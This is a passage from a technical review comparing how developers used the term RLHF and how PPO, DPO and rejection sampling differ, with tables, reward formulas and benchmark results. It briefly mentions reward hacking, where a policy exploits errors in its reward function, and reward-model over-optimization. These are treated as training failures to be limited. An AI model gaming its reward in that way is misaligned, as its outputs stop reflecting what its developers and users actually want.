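| | Qwen2 (2024) | Qwen2.5 (2024) | Apple (2024) | Apple (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the stage | RLHF | Offline and online reinforcement learning | RLHF | RLHF |
| Who judged the outputs? | People, models and programs | People and automated systems | People | People for general prompts; programs for maths and science |
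| Use of the reward model | Picked the best and worst new replies | Supplied the reward; set the order of prompts | Selected replies to imitate; supplied the reward | Supplied the reward for general prompts |
| Update | DPO, twice | DPO, then GRPO | Rejection sampling, DPO, IPO and MDLOO | RLOO |
| New human feedback between rounds? | None described | None described, though some labelled replies came from models already trained with reinforcement learning | Yes | None described |

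Of the four procedures, only Apple's from 2024 clearly calls for new human judgements in every round. Apple said one of its most important lessons was to refresh those judgements using a varied set of its best models. Its 2025 report has the same heading but describes no such rounds, so two reports from one company can use "RLHF" for training that differs on all four questions.

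## What OpenAI and Google have called RLHF since GPT-4

Apple and the Qwen Team wrote at length about the training they put under an RLHF heading. OpenAI and Google publish much less about how they train their main commercial models, often only a sentence or two. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI used "RLHF" for the InstructGPT recipe, although for GPT-4 a language model supplied part of the reward. In 2026, it described the training of GPT-6 Astra as "reinforcement learning" without saying whose feedback it used. Google used "RLHF" for its small Gemma models in 2024, and a year later wrote of "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" for Gemini 3 Pro.

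### ChatGPT and "the same methods as InstructGPT"

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it wrote that it had used RLHF with "the same methods as InstructGPT, but with slight differences in the data collection setup". It had also called the method behind text-davinci-002 "slightly different", but this time it explained the differences.

Human trainers wrote the demonstrations as whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could draw on suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT demonstrations, converted into dialogue. To collect comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It used the rankings to train reward models, trained the policy against those with PPO, and went through "several iterations of this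 process".

That short passage contains answers to all four questions, but not the number of iterations. OpenAI also traced some of ChatGPT's faults to the method. It attributed the chatbot's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers, and its false statements partly to the lack of a "source of truth" during reinforcement learning. Apple later added answer checks to its RLHF stage, which provide such a source at least for maths problems.

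### Two accounts of GPT-4's training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) consists of a main text and a "system card", which covers the model's risks and OpenAI's measures against them. Early in the main text, OpenAI states that it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF. It then cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for giving no further details about the model's size, the hardware, the data or the "training method". OpenAI planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

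The system card gives many of the missing details. In it, OpenAI calls RLHF its "primary method" for shaping the launched model's behavior and cites the InstructGPT paper for the procedure. OpenAI uses the term in the narrow sense here, describing the same three steps and naming the reinforcement learning method, "specifically, the PPO algorithm".

The main text and system card of the GPT-4 report share a sentence about an extra reward that GPT-4 received during training, with one important difference. The main text says the policy received it "during RLHF fine-tuning", and the system card says "during PPO fine-tuning". In early 2023, OpenAI evidently used the two terms for the same stage of training, but someone who read only the main text couldn't have known that.

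OpenAI did not explain what harm would come from naming the algorithm, and it can't have thought the harm very great, since it named PPO in the system card. Its reasons for withholding details make more sense for the number of comparisons and rounds. The system card's account of RLHF gives neither, and a competitor would need both to copy the training closely.

### Rule-based reward models

The extra reward came from what OpenAI called rule-based reward models (RBRMs). OpenAI added them because its instructions to labelers had left gaps. After ordinary RLHF, the model still gave dangerous advice in reply to some requests and refused other, harmless ones. When someone asked an early version of GPT-4 where to find cheap cigarettes, it replied that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products".

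An RBRM is GPT-4 itself, working as a classifier. It reads a reply and applies a set of written rules to it. OpenAI gave it instructions but no worked examples, which researchers call "zero-shot" use. OpenAI describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. People write a rubric for a category of content. The simplest example has four options: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as an evasive one), a reply with disallowed content, and a safe reply that does not refuse.
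2. Models and human reviewers sort prompts into categories. Most of the prompts come from users who have consented, and the rest come from testers, language models and existing datasets.
3. During PPO, the policy writes a reply to one of these prompts.
4. The classifier reads the reply and the rubric, and sometimes the prompt as well, and picks an option.
5. If the prompt asks for something harmful, a refusal earns extra reward. If the prompt is known to be safe, the policy earns extra reward for not refusing.
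6. PPO updates the policy using this signal together with the ordinary reward model's score.

The rubrics could be very detailed. The system card reproduces one with options lettered up to R. One option covers a bare refusal, which must open with an apology starting with "I" and must not contain the word "we", give reasons, or mention laws or policies. The classifier had to give its letter before its explanation, so the explanation could not influence the choice.

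OpenAI does not give the formula that combined the two signals. It does mention calculating the best weights for the RBRMs, so that they would "overcome undesired preferences" of the reward model. The simplest formula that fits this description is a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + w\,b(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward model's score, $b$ is the reward attached to the option the classifier picked, and $w$ is the weight. Any KL penalty would come on top. Suppose a user asks for instructions for making a bomb, and the reward model has learned from its labelers to favour detailed help:

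| Reply | Reward model | Rubric | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Rambling refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Instructions | 2.0 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With a weight of 0.5, the instructions still score highest, but the brief refusal overtakes them once the weight passes 0.75. If the weight were very large, a mistake by the classifier would outweigh whatever the reward model had learned from people.

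OpenAI also rewrote some of the reward model's training data where the two signals conflicted, and added synthetic examples of the desired refusals to the supervised stage to help "exploration during PPO". PPO can only reinforce replies that the policy writes, so a policy that never wrote a brief refusal could not be rewarded for one. To discourage needless refusals, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and used RBRMs to check that GPT-4 did not refuse them.

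### Model judgements under the old name

Anthropic had already called training on a model's judgements RLAIF. It had used AI comparisons to train a preference model, whereas OpenAI's classifier graded one reply at a time, and the grade was used directly in the reward. People wrote the rubrics but did not judge the replies that the classifier graded. By the definitions used here, GPT-4 therefore went through narrow RLHF and some RLAIF, but OpenAI called both RLHF.

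OpenAI also used GPT-4's judgements to produce some of the reward model's training data. The aim was to reduce invented claims in "closed-domain" tasks, where the model should rely on the text it has been given. GPT-4 answered a prompt and then listed the inventions in its own answer. If it found any, it rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version. If the new version passed, OpenAI kept the two answers as a comparison for training the reward model. Otherwise GPT-4 tried again, up to five times. This is closer to Anthropic's method, which also trains a reward model on AI judgements.

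To reduce general factual errors, OpenAI relied more on people. It collected further labelled comparisons and ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from about 30 percent for an earlier version to about 60 percent. That figure reflects all the measures against invented claims, so readers cannot tell from it whether the human or the AI judgements helped more.

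OpenAI's other results have the same limitation. GPT-4 complied with disallowed requests 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, and produced toxic text in 0.73 percent of cases on one test, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. But the two models differed in far more than the rubrics. OpenAI also found that the base model and "the RLHF model" did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Here "RLHF" includes the classifiers' contribution as well as the labelers', so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

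*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a later OpenAI paper, splits the rubric into short propositions, such as that the reply refuses or that it is judgmental. A grader model, this time with a few worked examples in its prompt, estimates the probability that each one is true. For each kind of response OpenAI might want (a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance), a set of rules ranks replies as ideal, less good or unacceptable. OpenAI then fitted weights to comparison data, using 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. A reply that is correct in substance but preachy can therefore lose only some of its reward. OpenAI may have set GPT-4's weights differently the year before.

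### "Reinforcement learning" for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, three and a half years after the GPT-4 report. In the card's few paragraphs on data and training, OpenAI writes that it trains its reasoning models "to reason through reinforcement learning". The models produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and through training they learn to refine it, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The section names no algorithm and does not mention human feedback. It describes what the models learn, and most of it applies to OpenAI's reasoning models in general.

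In the card's overview, OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning". The grader could have been a person, a reward model, another language model or a program. OpenAI also trained Astra against attacks from GPT-Red, an automated system designed to make a model misbehave. This explains where some of the training prompts came from, but not who or what scored the replies.

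OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the company's work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Listing the last two separately is poor evidence that reinforcement learning now mainly serves to improve reasoning, because the sentence was written to introduce a product and may not reflect how OpenAI divided up the training.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form prepared for the European Union, gives more detail about the data. OpenAI used some people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, and synthetic data from its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6. Its staff and vendors also created data, and "experienced professionals" produced examples of real office work. These people may have written tasks, written model answers or compared replies. The form does not mention preference data,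 but it covers where data came from, not what each kind was for. Anthropic did mention preference data in its training data summary for Opus 5.

These three documents show that Astra went through reinforcement learning and that people made some of its training data. They don't show that OpenAI stopped using human comparisons or PPO. Comparing GPT-4's documents with Astra's also doesn't show when the wording changed, because OpenAI released several generations of models in between.

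### Gemma and its unnamed algorithm

Google's most complete brief description of RLHF is in *Gemma* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on two small models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, that anyone can download. Google DeepMind collected pairwise preferences from human raters, fitted a reward function to them under the Bradley–Terry model, and trained the policy to maximize that reward with "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm".

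This is RLHF in the narrow sense, although the word "novel" suggests that the algorithm was not standard PPO. A reader can't tell whether the algorithm used a value model or what kept the policy from changing too fast. Apple's MDLOO was also new, but Apple named it and explained its parts, so other researchers could try it.

Google DeepMind also used a larger language model to judge Gemma's replies, but in a different role from GPT-4's classifiers. This "automatic rater" compared Gemma's replies with those of baseline models. Google DeepMind used the results to tune the training settings and to limit reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward function. It also used language models as judges when choosing the mix of data for supervised fine-tuning. The policy did not train on the rater's comparisons, but they influenced the final model by guiding the choice between training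 runs.

The description includes nothing about further rounds of feedback, so the answer to the fourth question is unknown. Google DeepMind found that both the supervised stage and RLHF were important for Gemma's performance. In human evaluations on about 1,000 prompts, an updated 7-billion-parameter Gemma won 61.2 percent of comparisons with a Mistral model of the same size, counting a tie as half a win. The two companies' models differed in everything from pretraining onwards, so this result is only weak evidence about the new algorithm.

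### Gemini's mixed sources of reward

Google describes post-training in less detail for its main commercial models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, "Reward Modeling" and "Reinforcement Learning" as the stages of post-training, and includes "human preference" data in the post-training dataset. Google probably trained the reward model on these preferences, as it had for Gemma, but the passage does not state this.

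Google also reports using more computation for reinforcement learning and focusing on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". The first is RLVR. The second usually means that a language model writes an assessment of a reply and the training software takes a score from it. It is unclear whether Google trained that model on human judgements, so this kind of reward could count as either RLHF or RLAIF. Google says that "algorithmic changes" made longer training more stable, but does not describe them.

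On LMArena, a site where people compare replies from different models, the new Pro and Flash models scored 122 and 111 points higher than their Gemini 1.5 counterparts. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 120 points means winning about two comparisons in three. Google credits the gains to better data, more computation, the algorithmic changes and new abilities, but does not say how much each contributed.

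Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* covers a version of Gemini 2.5 built for hard problems. Google trained this version with "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that could use data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. Google also called the algorithm it used for Gemma novel, but nothing else links that algorithm to these techniques.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Google lists the same three kinds for Gemma 4, a 2026 family of downloadable models. Google might list the preference data separately because it used them for something other than reinforcement learning, such as DPO. Equally, the preference data might have trained a reward model while the reinforcement learning data supplied prompts.

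Several pages later, Google DeepMind lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures. The card does not define "critic", but the word more likely means a model that judges replies than the value model it often refers to in reinforcement learning. A value model would be odd to list beside people as a source of feedback. If so, the phrase is more informative than "RLHF", because it shows that people were not the only judges. It would also describe GPT-4's training well. It does not specify the algorithm or whether a reward model was used, and because it appears only among the safety measures, it may not describe how Google trained the model's other abilities.

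Later cards refer back to this one. For training data, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, on which the newer model is based. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation" and names Gemini 3.6 Flash as the model's starting point. Such references let readers trace a model's history, but they don't necessarily show what Google changed in the latest round of training. They also stop at a new generation. Gemini 4 Argon has its own entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, so the 2025 phrase about critics may not apply to it.

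In the Gemini 3 Pro model card, Google describes model cards as a source of "essential information" and says that this one contains more of it than earlier cards did. Google does not cite competition or safety as a reason for withholding details, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

### How far a missing word can be trusted

| Document | Name for the training | Who or what judged | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
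| ChatGPT announcement (2022) | RLHF | People | PPO |
| GPT-4, training and safety sections of the main text (2023) | RLHF | People, and a model applying rubrics | Not named |
| GPT-4, system card (2023) | RLHF | People, and a model applying rubrics | PPO |
| Gemma (2024) | RLHF | People | "Novel", not named |
| Gemini 2.5, post-training section (2025) | Reinforcement learning | Human preferences, models and automatic checks | Not named |
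| Gemini 3 Pro card (2025) | Reinforcement learning "from human and critic feedback" | People and an undefined critic | Not named |
| GPT-6 Astra, training section of the system card (2026) | Reinforcement learning | Not stated | Not named |

The table may reflect differences in what OpenAI and Google chose to report rather than a steady retreat from PPO and human feedback. GPT-4 is the best example. Its two rows describe the same training run, but OpenAI named PPO in one part of the document and left it out of the main text. If OpenAI had published only the main text, readers could have mistaken the omission for a change of method. Similarly, Google mentioned a critic for Gemini 3 Pro, but not in the section on training data.

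Outside assessors have also struggled with Google's wording. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on openness, marks Google's data acquisition methods as "Not disclosed". The assessors objected that Google did not use their categories and that its phrase "for example" left it unclear whether its list was complete. Their own guidance gives RLHF as an example and describes it as training on "model-generated outputs with human preference annotations". That description would fit PPO, DPO and rejection sampling equally well, so a developer could get full marks on this question and still leave readers unsure how it had trained its model.

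## The cases compared, with the narrow and wide definitions of RLHF

This table gives the answers to the four questions for each case, with the label the developer used. "Unknown" means the answer can't be determined from the documents already discussed.

| Case | Developer's label | Who judged the outputs? | Use of the reward model | Update | New human feedback between rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
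| InstructGPT (2022) | RLHF | People | Supplied the reward | PPO | Some; number of rounds unknown |
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | "InstructGPT", later FeedME | People | None | Imitation of top-rated samples | Unknown |
| Anthropic's assistant (April 2022) | "Iterated online RLHF" | People | Supplied the reward | PPO | Yes, for helpfulness |
| text-davinci-003 (2022) | PPO | People | Supplied the reward | PPO | Unknown |
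| ChatGPT (2022) | RLHF | People | Supplied the reward | PPO | Yes |
| Constitutional AI, second stage (2022) | RLAIF | A model for harm; people for helpfulness | Supplied the reward | PPO | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | RLHF | People; a model applying rubrics | Supplied part of the reward | PPO | Unknown |
| DPO as first outlined (2023) | "RL-free" | People | None | DPO | No |
| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | RLHF | People | Selected replies; supplied the reward for PPO | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Yes |
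| RS-DPO (2024) | RLHF | A reward model | Selected pairs | DPO | No |
| Gemma (2024) | RLHF | People | Supplied the reward | Unnamed RL algorithm | Unknown |
| Claude 3 (2024) | "Human feedback techniques" | People and models | Unknown | Unnamed RL algorithm | Unknown |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Methods listed by name | People; others unknown | Unknown | Rejection sampling, PPO and DPO | Unknown |
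| *RLHF Workflow* (2024) | "Online iterative RLHF" | A reward model fitted to public datasets | Selected pairs | DPO, repeated | No |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | RLHF on the card, DPO in the paper | People; also models and programs for the SFT data | Selected replies | Imitation of selected replies, then DPO | Yes |
| Qwen2 (2024) | RLHF | People, models and programs | Selected pairs | DPO, twice | None described |
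| Apple (2024) | RLHF | People | Selected replies; supplied the reward | Rejection sampling, DPO, IPO and MDLOO | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | Offline and online reinforcement learning | People and automated systems | Supplied the reward | DPO, then GRPO | None described |
| Qwen3, reasoning stage (2025) | "Reasoning RL" | Answer checks | None described | Reinforcement learning | None described |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Reinforcement learning | People, models and programs | Unknown | Unnamed RL algorithm | Unknown |
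| Apple (2025) | RLHF | People for general prompts; programs for maths and science | Supplied the reward for general prompts | RLOO | None described |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Reinforcement learning "from human and critic feedback" | People and an undefined critic | Unknown | Unnamed RL algorithm | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | "Substantial post-training" | Unknown | Unknown | Unnamed RL algorithm | Unknown |
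| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Reinforcement learning | Unknown | Unknown | Unnamed RL algorithm | Unknown |

### What changed and what stayed

The developers called their training RLHF in twelve of these cases. PPO is the part of the 2022 recipe they replaced most often. Four of the twelve models, none later than GPT-4, were updated with PPO alone, and Llama 2 combined it with rejection sampling. Google DeepMind did not name Gemma's algorithm, and the other six used DPO, RLOO or a mixture of methods.

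The reward model outlasted the other parts of RLHF. All twelve cases had one, including those that updated the policy with DPO, but its use changed. In six cases, it supplied some or all of the reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm. In four, it only selected the replies or pairs the policy learned from. In Llama 2 and Apple's 2024 models, it did both.

Human judgement persisted in nearly as many cases. People judged at least some of the outputs for all twelve models except those from the two research projects, RS-DPO and *RLHF Workflow*, where a reward model labelled the new pairs. These counts come from unusually detailed or prominent reports, so they are a poor guide to how common each method is across the industry.

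The names RLAIF and RLVR replace "HF" to show a change in the source of feedback. GPT-4's rubrics, Qwen2's code tests and Apple's answer checks were also new sources of feedback, but their developers kept the name "RLHF". The amount of human feedback left doesn't explain the difference, because people had supplied many of the comparisons for what Anthropic called RLAIF. The purpose of each document probably matters more. Anthropic was presenting AI feedback as a new method and needed to distinguish it from RLHF. OpenAI, the Qwen Team and Apple were describing finished models, and had added another source of feedback to a stage that already had a name.

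New algorithms for updating the policy, such as DPO and MDLOO, also got names. Those names refer only to the algorithms, so a developer could use one of them and still call the whole stage RLHF.

### Three definitions

Many researchers define RLHF by its procedure. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) use the term for methods that collect human feedback, fit a reward model and optimize the policy. In their formal description, the last step uses reinforcement learning, but they don't require a particular algorithm. The feedback can be comparisons, scores, labels or corrections. They exclude training on people's written comments without a reward model, and count DPO among the supervised techniques that can complement or replace reinforcement learning.

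The definition of RLHF affects Casper and colleagues' conclusions, because they call a flaw in RLHF "fundamental" if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Under a wider definition, some of the same flaws might count as fixable.

The procedural definition is still common. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) divides RLHF into supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, "usually" with PPO, and presents DPO as an alternative. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), a paper on errors in preference data, does the same. In *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, Guruprakash and Krithika (2026) include PPO in their description of RLHF and discuss DPO and Constitutional AI as its "successors".

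Other researchers define RLHF by its objective, which is to maximize a reward that represents human preferences, with a KL penalty, as InstructGPT did. Rafailov and colleagues sometimes use the term this way, and so does Lambert when discussing DPO.

The third definition, from Kaufmann and colleagues, depends on the source of the data. It covers any approach that uses human feedback to define a reinforcement learning agent's objective. They include "RLHF without reward learning", in which people's feedback trains the policy directly, and they accept advice and written comments as feedback. Their definition can therefore include the training on written comments that Casper and colleagues exclude. It still requires a reinforcement learning agent, which the wide sense used here does not.

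*Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of the limits of RLHF, lists DPO, RLOO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) as "RLHF methods". ORPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference model and therefore no KL penalty. Neither the procedural definition nor the objective-based one would include ORPO, so the list makes most sense if RLHF means any method that trains on human preference data.

Some papers use more than one definition. The abstract of *OpenRLHF* calls the software an "RLHF framework" and then lists "RLHF, DPO, rejection sampling" among the methods it implements, so RLHF is both the whole collection and one item in it. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Kuwata et al., 2026) defines RLHF as using a reward model, then describes DPO under the same heading as a way to avoid one.

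Lambert also moves between definitions in the 2026 textbook. The basic pipeline has a reward model and "an RL optimizer of choice", which matches the procedural definition. But the abstract includes rejection sampling and direct alignment algorithms among the optimization stages "in using RLHF". In the accompanying RLHF Book slides, "a human (or AI) annotator" chooses between the replies, so some of what Anthropic called RLAIF would count as RLHF.

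### Testing the definitions

Most of the cases from 2022 fit all three definitions, so they don't help to choose between them. These are the harder ones:

| Training | Did the developer call it RLHF? | Reward model plus reinforcement learning | Human preference under a KL penalty | Human judgements of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Implied at first | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 2-Chat before PPO | Yes | Only if repeated rejection sampling counts | Roughly | Yes |
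| One-off DPO on human comparisons | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | On the model card | No | Yes, in the DPO step | Yes |
| Constitutional AI's training on harm | No | No, a model judged | No | No |
| GPT-4's rubric rewards | Yes | No, a model judged | No | No |
| Qwen2's DPO on checked maths answers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Apple's maths rewards (2025) | Yes | No, a program judged | No | No |

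The procedural definition correctly excludes text-davinci-002, which OpenAI's index classed as supervised fine-tuning, and DPO as its inventors presented it. It wrongly excludes Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, whose developers used the name "RLHF" without a reinforcement learning algorithm. The result for Llama 2's early versions, which used rejection sampling, depends on which sentence of Casper and colleagues' paper the reader applies. Rejection sampling optimizes the policy against a reward model, as the paper's opening definition requires, but it is doubtful whether this is reinforcement learning, which the paper's formal description requires.

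The definition by objective fits Llama 3.1 better. It also nearly fits rejection sampling, even though that method has no explicit KL penalty. In the blue-sky example, the best policy under a KL penalty with a weight of about 0.58 gives the clear reply B 76 percent of the time, the same as picking the best of four replies. The main difference is that the policy under the penalty gives the irrelevant reply C 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.16 percent for the best of four.

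Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, makes the stronger claim that the selected replies approach the KL-penalized optimum as the number of samples grows. This can't be true for a fixed penalty weight, because B's share of the selected replies approaches 100 percent with more samples, while the KL-penalized optimum always leaves some probability on A and C.

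A bigger problem is that the objective excludes almost nothing unless the definition also specifies where the reward came from. For any policy $\pi$ that uses only replies the reference model could give, set the reward to

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

By the formula behind DPO, $\pi$ is then the best possible policy, even if it learned only by imitating demonstrations. For example, the samples that passed the filter for text-davinci-002 follow the best policy for a reward equal to the logarithm of each reply's chance of being rated 7, with the older models as the reference and a penalty weight of 1.

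Krishnamurthy's review lists RLHF, DPO, rejection sampling and RLVR separately in its abstract, then describes all four as ways of pursuing one KL-penalized objective with different rewards. The shared objective is useful for seeing what the methods have in common, but it can't be used to distinguish RLHF from RLVR. It also doesn't fit every case, since Krishnamurthy's own example of RLVR, a small open-source chatbot project called nanochat, trains on maths problems with no KL penalty.

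To exclude RLVR, the definition has to require a reward based on human preferences, so it also depends on the source of the data. Defining RLHF by human judgements alone is simpler and covers Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, but it also covers text-davinci-002, one-off DPO, and methods that Ouyang and colleagues distinguish from RLHF.

None of the three definitions covers the last three rows of the table, where developers include a model's or a program's judgements in what they call RLHF. Those rows make more sense if "RLHF" names a stage of training. Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and RLVR, and places RLHF within the second. A developer who uses "RLHF" for whatever follows supervised fine-tuning can add answer checks to that stage and still call it RLHF. But this usage would also cover the later stages of Constitutional AI and Qwen2.5, whose developers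 chose other names, and it gives readers no information about the method.

### Whether the meaning drifted

One could accept all these differences and still argue that the meaning didn't change, because "RLHF" always named a family of methods and InstructGPT only made one of them famous. The 2017 experiments used different algorithms from InstructGPT, and Casper and colleagues' 2023 definition allows any reinforcement learning method, including GRPO and RLOO.

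Kaufmann and colleagues give a history that extends this argument to DPO. Researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning, the older field from which RLHF grew, often trained a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. DPO could therefore be a return to an older approach in the same line of research, and calling it RLHF would not require a new meaning of the term.

This is convincing when the reinforcement learning algorithm changes. Apple's use of RLOO on human preferences in 2025 was RLHF in the same sense as InstructGPT. It is less convincing for DPO, because Kaufmann and colleagues also observe that, in practice, people associated direct training with the older name and reward models with "RLHF". They say researchers hardly used direct training for a long time, until work on language models revived it. They also observe that people increasingly apply "RLHF" to feedback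 other than comparisons and rankings. That is also a change of meaning, but in the kind of feedback rather than the algorithm.

The family argument also doesn't address a reader's main complaint, that the wider use of the term wasn't made clear to them. People who learned the term in 2022 learned the narrow sense from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Anthropic's assistant, and new readers still learn it from reviews such as Guruprakash and Krithika's. Even if experts had always meant something broader, these readers had no reason to suspect it when Meta used the same phrase for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

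The complaint is fairer for some documents than for others. The Qwen Team and Apple explained their methods under the RLHF heading, so anyone who read those sections knew what had changed. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gave no such explanation.

Lambert recalls that in early 2023 RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training, whereas it is now "just one piece" of it. So although the term now covers more algorithms, it refers to a smaller part of a model's training. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) avoids some of the confusion by contrasting "online RLHF algorithms" with "offline preference optimization" such as DPO.

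In a 2023 critique of RLHF, Casper and colleagues proposed a list of details for companies to disclose to the public or to auditors. The list includes how companies chose and trained the human evaluators, what type of feedback they collected, what loss function they used for the reward model, and how they evaluated the reward model and the policy. It does not include the algorithm that updated the policy. Meta could therefore have disclosed every item for Llama 3.1 without revealing that it had replaced PPO with DPO, although a developer that used only one-off DPO would have had to disclose that it had no separate reward model.

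## Experiments on whether PPO, rejection sampling and DPO produce different models

Calling all these methods "RLHF" would do little harm if they produced much the same model. Researchers have tested whether they do by training one starting model in different ways, usually on the same data, and comparing the results. In most of these tests, PPO did better than a single run of DPO. But changing the data or PPO's settings often affected the results more than changing the algorithm, and part of PPO's advantage seems to come from training on new replies generated by the policy itself.

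### Over-optimization under three methods

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the over-optimization that Stiennon and colleagues had seen in summaries, and compared best-of-N with PPO. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

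They measured how far each method had moved the model by its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N, a formula gives this directly. Let $u$ be the share of the model's replies that score lower than a given reply. Picking the best of $N$ multiplies that reply's probability by $Nu^{N-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the picked replies gives

$$\text{KL}_{\text{best-of-}N}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

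With 16 samples, the formula gives $2.773-0.938=1.835$. The value grows slowly, reaching 5.9 with 1,000 samples and 10.0 with 60,000. The formula assumes that no two replies tie. The blue-sky example has only three possible replies, so ties are common, and best-of-4 moves the model by 0.52 instead of the formula's 0.64.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell under both methods, but along different curves. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were

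$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. PPO needed far more KL divergence both to improve the model and to spoil it. Best-of-N always samples from the starting model, while each PPO step builds on the last. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO peaked at a higher gold score. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimized. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warned that this could depend on their settings.

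DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fitted the GPT-4-judged win rates of DPO and related methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. A warning about over-optimization in "RLHF" therefore applies to all three methods, even if it sets in at different points.

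### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

DPO's inventors reported that it did slightly better than PPO at summarizing Reddit posts. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still cites their GPT-4-judged win rates of about 61 percent for DPO and 57 percent for PPO. Two larger comparisons in 2024 favoured PPO.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's human comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's replies 42 percent of the time and the DPO model's 30 percent, with the rest tied. The gap was much wider in programming, where they used a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama:

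| Training | APPS, introductory problems solved (%) | CodeContests, problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 | 15.2 |
| DPO | Not tested | 0.0 |
| Repeated DPO | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 22.4 |

After one pass through the CodeContests data, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments. Software tests supplied the reward for PPO on these problems, so this was RLVR by the definitions used here, and the results are evidence about the algorithms, not about learning from human feedback. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 29.4 percent of the introductory problems, while SFT alone solved 30.0 percent.

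PPO's settings mattered even more. After Xu and colleagues' first PPO run, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 18.0 percent of the introductory problems, less than half its score before PPO. Rescaling the advantages raised this to 38.1 percent, larger batches to 42.3, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4. The worst and best PPO runs were 26 points apart, compared with 10 points between the best run and repeated DPO. A weak PPO run could explain why DPO's inventors got the opposite result, though they also used a different task.

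Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They prefer the term "learning from preferences" to "RLHF" because "the human and reinforcement learning aspects are not always present". Starting from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, they trained a DPO model and a PPO model on each of five preference datasets, using up to 60,908 examples from each, and tested the models on 11 benchmarks.

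| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 |
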